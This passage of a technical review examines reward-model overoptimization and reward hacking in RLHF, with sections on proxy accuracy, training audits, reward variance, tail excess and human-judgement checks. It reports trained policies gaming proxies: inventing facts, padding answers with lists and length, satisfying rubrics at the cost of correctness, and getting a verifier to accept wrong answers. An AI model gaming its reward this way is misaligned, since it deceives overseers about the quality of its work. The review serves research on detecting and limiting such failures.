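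### Proxies matched on accuracy

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by holding accuracy nearly constant. Policies from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families each wrote two responses to 20,000 prompts, and the researchers used the gold reward to turn these into 111,515 training pairs. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

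Trained on 20,000 pairs each, the Qwen proxies reached an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.797 for Llama and 0.786 for OLMo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained new Qwen proxies on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered their average accuracy to 0.795, close to the target of 0.792. For reinforcement learning, they picked the Qwen and Llama proxies closest in accuracy, both at 0.798, and trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each, with three seeds per combination.

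Their main measure is the capture index, the share of the proxy's gain that gold reward doesn't match:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{rise in gold reward}}{\text{rise in proxy score}}$$

The proxy score and gold reward are both measured in standard deviations. If the proxy score rises by 2 and gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4. A negative index means gold reward rose more than the proxy score.

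| Policy | Proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The matched proxies had equal accuracy but produced different curves. For a given policy, their indices were similar under best-of-n and at the end of reinforcement learning, but at 4 nats of reinforcement learning the index was 0.28 lower with the Llama proxy for both policies. Despite the similar final indices, the policies trained on the Qwen proxy invented facts, while those trained on the Llama proxy avoided answering.

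The choice of policy affected the final index more than the choice of proxy did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama policy's weaker starting point, which they think left less real improvement available from training. Held-out accuracy is a single number for each proxy, but the index also changed a lot within a run. In one run with the Qwen policy and proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

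Larger differences in training data did matter. At best-of-64, the average index across all combinations of policy and proxy family fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. More training data usually raises accuracy as well, so a large accuracy gap is still useful evidence.

Proxies scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this didn't make them detectably easier to exploit. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models, by contrast, had poor PPO results. One possible reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues trained every proxy on equal shares of responses from all three families, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

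### Checking gold reward during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional gold scores could prevent training from going wrong. In these audits, a randomly chosen response received its gold reward instead of its proxy score. If the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set tolerance, the policy also received a penalty proportional to the excess. The penalty was larger when audits were rarer, so that audit probability times penalty size stayed constant. Targeted audits instead checked responses that the training proxy scored much higher than a proxy from another family did.

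| Audit | Share of responses audited | Capture index | Win rate over the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.41 | 66.6% |
| Random, largest fine | 2% | 0.20 | 67.2% |
| Random, medium fine | 5% | 0.21 | 70.9% |
| Random, smallest fine | 20% | 0.11 | 71.4% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 0.05 | 73.1% |
| Gold reward throughout, no fine | 100% | −0.26 | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency. This may be partly because a few huge fines dominated the training updates when audits were rare. Random checks were about as efficient per audit as targeted ones.

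Two models from the unrelated Gemma family judged the win rates, because the gold reward had been used in training and was no longer a neutral measure. The 2% row shows why separate judges were necessary, since those audits halved the capture index but hardly improved the policy.

A 5% audit rate required about 15,000 gold scores per run, which a gold model can easily produce. In an adaptation experiment, however, auditing responses to Korean prompts would mean using target labels.

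### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues proved that low reward variance slows reinforcement learning, and they also tested how well reward variance predicts a policy's improvement. They measure reward variance on a common scale, as the variance of the proxy's scores across the current policy's responses to the same prompt.

Razin and colleagues trained five proxies for a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters, varying how many training pairs came from that policy. The proxy trained entirely on the policy's own responses ranked them correctly 66.0% of the time and other models' responses 63.0% of the time. The proxy trained on none of the policy's responses ranked them correctly 58.7% of the time and other models' responses 76.2% of the time, and its reward variance was half as large. They also built a proxy that ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores.

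| Measure before training | Correlation with gold reward gained after one epoch |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only a few reward models. The negative ones partly reflect the artificial proxy, which was perfectly accurate and slow to train against. They also cover only the first epoch. With longer training, gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned proxies than under the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell.

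High variance doesn't guarantee useful training either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score, but it was inaccurate and gold reward didn't rise correspondingly. Variance therefore indicates how quickly a policy will change but doesn't show whether it will improve. It doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses.

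Razin and colleagues found that proxies that were accurate only on other models' responses tended to train policies poorly and cause reward hacking, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing accuracy on the policy's own responses. The difference probably comes from how each group made its proxies. Wen and colleagues flipped labels, which makes a proxy worse on every kind of response, so almost any test set will reveal the damage. Razin and colleagues trained proxies on different responses, which makes a proxy better on some kinds of response and worse on others. Domain adaptation is more like training on different responses, so its accuracy tests should use the policy's own responses to target prompts.

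### Tail calibration

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the quality of the proxy's top-ranked responses directly, because these are the ones that best-of-n selects. With Q(u) again the average gold reward at proxy rank u, and μ the average over all responses, the tail excess is

$$T_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u)-\mu\big)\,du$$

Setting τ to 0.99 gives the average gold reward of the 1% of responses the proxy scores highest, minus the average over all responses. A negative value means those top-scored responses are worse on average than a random response.

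The choice of τ can change the sign of the tail excess. In the earlier example of a pool of five responses, gold scores average 0 overall and 0.35 for the two responses the proxy ranks highest, but the one it ranks first scores −0.2. The tail excess is therefore positive for the top 40% and negative for the top 20%. The tail's width should roughly match the intended optimization pressure, which for best-of-n means using about the top 1/n.

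Gui and colleagues searched for the four curve shapes in Frick and colleagues' public pools of 32 responses. To test tail excess on these pools, they split the prompts in half for each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. If the top four responses were worse than average on one half, they chose a smaller n from that half and tested it on the other. A smaller n clearly helped in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them on programming. Tail excess separated these nine cases from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

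Pairwise accuracy did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.972, and the difference was not significant. Gui and colleagues accept that accuracy can predict these failures, but they calculated it separately for each task, on the same kind of responses that best-of-n was selecting from. Predicting the failures from a general benchmark score would have been a harder test. The spread of the highest proxy scores, which can be calculated without gold scores, had an AUC of only 0.355.

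Tail excess is a useful shortcut only if the gold model scores just some of the responses in the pool. An experimenter who has gold scores for all of them can already calculate the whole best-of-n curve. Suppose there are 1,000 responses to each of 500 prompts. For each prompt, the gold model could score the ten responses that each proxy ranks highest, plus ten random responses to estimate the average. Comparing two proxies this way takes at most 15,000 gold scores instead of 500,000.

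The measure can't detect problems that appear only when n exceeds the size of the pool, or problems with responses that only a trained policy would write.

### What to screen for and when to run the curve

The measures that take little compute are most useful for rejecting proxies. They should all use target-domain prompts and responses from the policy that will be optimized.

| Measure | Reason to reject or repair a proxy | What a good result leaves open |
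|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, separately for each domain | Close to or below chance in the target domain | Errors among the highest-ranked responses |
| Reward variance, on a common scale | Too low for reinforcement learning to make progress | Whether a higher proxy score means a better response |
| Tail excess | Negative at the intended n | Larger n, and anything reinforcement learning discovers |

Researchers running a gold-reward experiment can use the withheld target labels to measure accuracy and tail excess. A developer without such labels can measure only the variance in the target domain, which is the least informative of the three measures about quality.

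Choosing between an adapted proxy and a baseline of similar accuracy, choosing n, and choosing a stopping point all still require a curve. So does claiming that the gain from adaptation survives stronger optimization, because none of these measures shows how the gap between the two proxies will change. The best-of-n curve should come first, since it requires no policy training, but a good result there is not enough if the proxy is meant for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did best under best-of-16, but PPO gained at most 2.3 points from them.

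## Checking whether gold-model results hold for human judgement

Even a complete gold-reward curve shows only how the gold model scores the responses. Human ratings might peak at a different point, or show no gap between an adapted proxy and its baseline. There are five main reasons to doubt that the gold model's scores would match human ratings, and an experimenter can at least partly test each one.

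### Labels and intent

Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiment measures how a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the labels, but not how it might exploit differences between the labels and what people actually want. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people judging it approved, so comparing the reward model with their labels would not have revealed the problem.

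Replacing the gold model with human raters wouldn't close this gap, because ordinary RLHF uses the same kind of label. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that both crowdworkers and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. The objection therefore applies to preference labels in general, and a gold-reward experiment can still fairly model how developers train on them.

One check is to have evaluators judge something other than what the labels measured. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy to satisfy lists of medical grading criteria, then had three frontier models compare it with the original policy. The judges favored the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but favored the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.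 On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, so the policy gained little by leaving anything out. Because the preference reversed when the criteria were removed, the first result is weak evidence that training improved the policy, though no human judges were used to settle the disagreement.

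### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

If the gold model and the proxy both overrate lists, a policy can raise both scores by filling its answers with lists. The experiment would then miss overoptimization that a person would notice.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied where shared errors come from. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, these models were almost equally accurate. At 3 billion parameters, for example, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

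The reward models disagreed much more under optimization. Reward models from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. When one reward model selected a response, models from the same pretraining run scored it higher than models from other runs did, and this difference remained with larger models. Reinforcement learning also reduced agreement on how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

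Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the policies with a larger T5 reward model, which was pretrained separately but trained on the same preference data. They also prompted PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, to compare responses. PaLM 2's judgements revealed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as KL divergence grew. The larger reward model had therefore missed some of the reward hacking, despite its size and separate pretraining. Wolf and colleagues justify using their gold model in place of people by saying it is larger than the proxies, but greater size doesn't make a model's judgements more like a person's.

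Ensembles built from different pretraining runs helped. In best-of-n summarization with the largest proxies, they won 90% of comparisons with the initial policy, against 87.3% for ensembles from a single run and 85.3% for single reward models. But some errors were common to every member:

- In helpfulness training, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data.
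- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimizing against an ensemble of reward models leads to the policy that is best for their average reward. Averaging therefore preserves any bias the models share.

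An adaptation experiment is partly protected from the gold model's errors, because errors that raise both curves equally cancel in the difference. They no longer cancel if the adaptation changes how much the proxy has in common with the gold model. Hidden-state regularization could cause such a change when the proxy and the gold model start from the same base model, and pseudo-labels could cause one when the teacher and the gold model are related.

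A good test is to use a second gold model from another family, trained on different preference data. Scoring the existing responses with it shows whether the result depends on the evaluator. Repeating the experiment with it as the labeller, as Ackermann and colleagues did with GPT-4.1 nano, shows whether the result also depends on the labels. High agreement between two models offers only limited reassurance about human judgement. Wang and colleagues report that judges from an unrelated family agreed with their gold reward on 85% to 86% of pairs, but that comparison included no human judgements.

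### Reliability in the target domain

An unreliable gold model does the most harm in the target domain, where the experiment compares the adapted proxy with its baseline. Suppose the gold model ignores Korean politeness levels, and domain-invariant training removes politeness from the proxy's features. Korean readers would notice the decline, but the gold reward wouldn't fall.

The check is to measure agreement with people separately in each domain. Here are some published figures:

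| Study and material | Model's agreement with people | People's agreement with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, general instructions | 65% with the majority of three people | 66% with the same kind of majority |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, news articles (new domain) | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, engineering questions (source) | 62% to 78%, depending on the person | 69% |
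| Karouzos and colleagues, cooking questions (target) | 62% to 80%, depending on the person | 77% |

The news result is encouraging because that reward model had trained only on Reddit summaries. The cooking result is less clear. On average, the judge agreed with the three annotators 72% of the time, about 5 points below the rate at which people agreed with each other, whereas on engineering questions it was slightly above. With only 60 items per domain, each figure has a standard error of around 6 points, so the gap on cooking could be due to chance.

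The annotators also didn't need cooking expertise. Karouzos and colleagues note that models trained only on engineering answers treated cooking as a problem in heat management. They add that the judge still found these answers helpful, but a cook might have rated them lower.

They collected no human judgements for news summaries, where pseudo-labels produced the largest gains. The win rates for news compare the model's summaries with the dataset's own, which may be easy to beat. In the 2020 summarization study, labelers gave the dataset's summaries an average of 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Much of that difference came from length, but some of the dataset's summaries omitted key points or added information that wasn't in the article.

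High agreement isn't enough in any case. Suppose people are evenly split between the adapted and baseline policies. If the gold model reverses 25% of their verdicts in each direction, it also finds a tie. But if it reverses 35% of the verdicts for the baseline and only 15% of those for the adapted policy, the adapted policy's win rate becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 60\%$$

Overall agreement is 75% in both cases. If the gold model's error rate is the same whichever policy people preferred, its errors shrink a real lead but can't reverse it. If the error rates differ, they can create a lead where none exists. The experimenter should therefore report agreement separately for pairs where people preferred the adapted policy and pairs where they preferred the baseline.

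### Responses unlike those the gold model knows

The gold model is itself a trained reward model, so its scores may become unreliable as the policy moves away from ordinary responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports such a decline for ROUGE, a metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised model, but on only about 50%, which is chance, for summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on those summaries. A learned evaluator can therefore remain more accurate than ROUGE, but its accuracy needs checking at several levels of optimization pressure.

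Problems with checkable answers allow a test that doesn't depend on the gold model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train policies against an imperfect verifier, which accepts or rejects each answer. After only 320 sampled responses per run, the verifier's acceptance rate on test problems had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern.

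This check works well across languages because a mathematics problem has the same answer in English and Korean. The experimenter could include a few hundred such problems among the evaluation prompts and plot correctness beside gold reward. If gold reward on these problems keeps rising after correctness has started to fall, the gold model is no longer reliable on them. Correctness doesn't measure tone, relevance or clarity, so a good result doesn't show how well the gold model judges ordinary conversation.

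### Noise and disagreement among people

People are less consistent than a deterministic labelling rule, and Dubois and colleagues found that this inconsistency can determine whether overoptimization appears at all.

The experiment compared three sources of labels: crowdworkers, a varied pool of 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the labels flipped, and a single GPT-4 prompt. Each source provided labels for training policies and then judged those policies, with no labels flipped when the simulated pool judged. With crowdworkers and the simulated pool, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. With the single GPT-4 prompt, they didn't fall. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO, which strongly disagreed with the human results.

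Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the labels were. A held-out label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 43% for the noisy pool, but only 10% for GPT-4. More consistent labels probably produced a better proxy, which took more optimization to exploit. Low agreement with people doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

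The original experiments showed that the gold score can fall without label noise, but a clean-label experiment with a capable proxy may overestimate how much optimization it takes to reach the peak. Running the comparison with both clean and noisy labels shows whether the adapted proxy's lead depends on unrealistically consistent labels. Randomly flipping labels can't represent groups of people who consistently want different things, which would require several gold models with different preferences.

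### Curves judged by people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* contains an early human-judged curve. Labelers compared the reference summaries with summaries from PPO policies trained against one reward model with different KL penalties. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences. In 2023, Dubois and colleagues found the same rise and fall in human-judged quality under PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a policy on its own best-of-n responses.

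Recent human evidence covers a much narrower range. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to the items a proxy scored highly and measured how the average human rating changed. For a small KL divergence K, they prove that the gain is approximately

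$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

This is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with α = A and β = −B. On summaries at K = 0.10, where the average gain was 0.215, including the second term reduced the average prediction error from 0.031 to 0.017. The match is less informative than it looks, because the formula is a series expansion that holds for almost any proxy at low enough optimization pressure. Choi and colleagues tested it mainly up to 0.10 nats, while even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. Their results therefore support the formula at the start of the curve but don't test whether it predicts the downturn.

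Mahmoud and colleagues provide more recent evidence of a downturn, though without human judges. They tested policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. With a weak training verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score was still rising at the last checkpoint when the verifier was stronger.

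The human curves therefore have the same general shape as the gold-reward curves. They rise, peak and, if the proxy is weak enough, fall. The fitted coefficients don't carry over, because the older human curves measure win rates, which can't go below zero, while the gold-reward formulas fall without limit. None of these human curves compares an adapted proxy with an unadapted one, so it isn't known whether human judgements would show the same crossing point.

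Simulated labels seem more reliable for ranking methods than for judging whether a particular policy is good. Dubois and colleagues trained and judged several methods once with simulated annotators and once with people. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 among the handful of methods they trained themselves. But PPO on simulated labels raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, while human judges gave a policy trained this way a win rate of 43%, no better than the 44% for the policy it started from. They gave PPO on human labels 55%. An adaptation method that does best in a gold-reward experiment may be worth using, but the developer should retrain on human labels before deploying a policy.

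### How many human judgements are enough

A human check needs only a few points on the curve, but each point needs a reasonable sample. Suppose people compare the two policies' responses directly, with one judgement per prompt, and the adapted policy's true win rate is 55% instead of 50%. To detect this difference of five percentage points with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes

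$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^{2} \approx 780$$

judgements. Other designs need more:

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| A 55% win rate for the adapted policy over the baseline, compared directly | 780 |
| Win rates of 55% and 50% against a common reference, on separate prompts | 1,560 for each policy |
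| A fall in the adapted policy's win rate from 55% to 50% between two levels of pressure | 1,560 at each level |

Using human judgements to test whether the gain shrinks (last row) takes four times as many judgements as establishing the gain at one point.

Rater noise quickly increases the number of judgements needed. If careful judges would give a win rate of 55%, and ordinary raters randomly reverse a quarter of the verdicts, the observed win rate is only 52.5%. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 3,130 judgements. Taking the majority of three raters on each prompt reduces the number of prompts to about 1,660 but raises the number of judgements to almost 5,000. The money is therefore better spent on new prompts than on repeated ratings.

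Under best-of-n, both proxies choose from the same pool of responses, so they sometimes select the same one. The result is then a tie, and nobody needs to judge it. If this happens on 40% of prompts, detecting a 55% win rate, with ties counted as half a win, takes about 470 prompts, and people judge only about 280 of them.

These samples are affordable. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, 780 direct comparisons at each of three points would cost about $700. Many published checks are far smaller. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), an image-generation paper, one author judged images for 30 prompts. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) uses a language-model judge and 32 prompts per dataset to compare policies across KL penalties. With about 30 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95%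 interval of roughly ±18 points, so neither check could reliably detect a five-point difference.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the researchers regraded responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the automated judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats this as close agreement, but an average over all steps can't show whether the judge's scores become too high late in training. The researchers also used the same grading criteria as the judge, so the check would miss any flaw in the criteria.

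In an adaptation experiment, human ratings are most useful at low pressure, just past the point where the gold curves cross, and at the highest pressure a developer would use. If the curves never cross, the experimenter can collect the middle set of ratings near the baseline's peak. Raters should see the responses in random order without knowing which proxy selected them, and for a Korean target domain they should be Korean readers. The experimenter should also record response lengths, because adjusting for length in the 2020 summarization study lowered people's preference for the trained policies by about 5 points. If human ratings and gold scores differ on which policy is better at the highest pressure, the human ratings should decide the verdict there, and the gold curve is reliable at most up to the last point where the two agreed.
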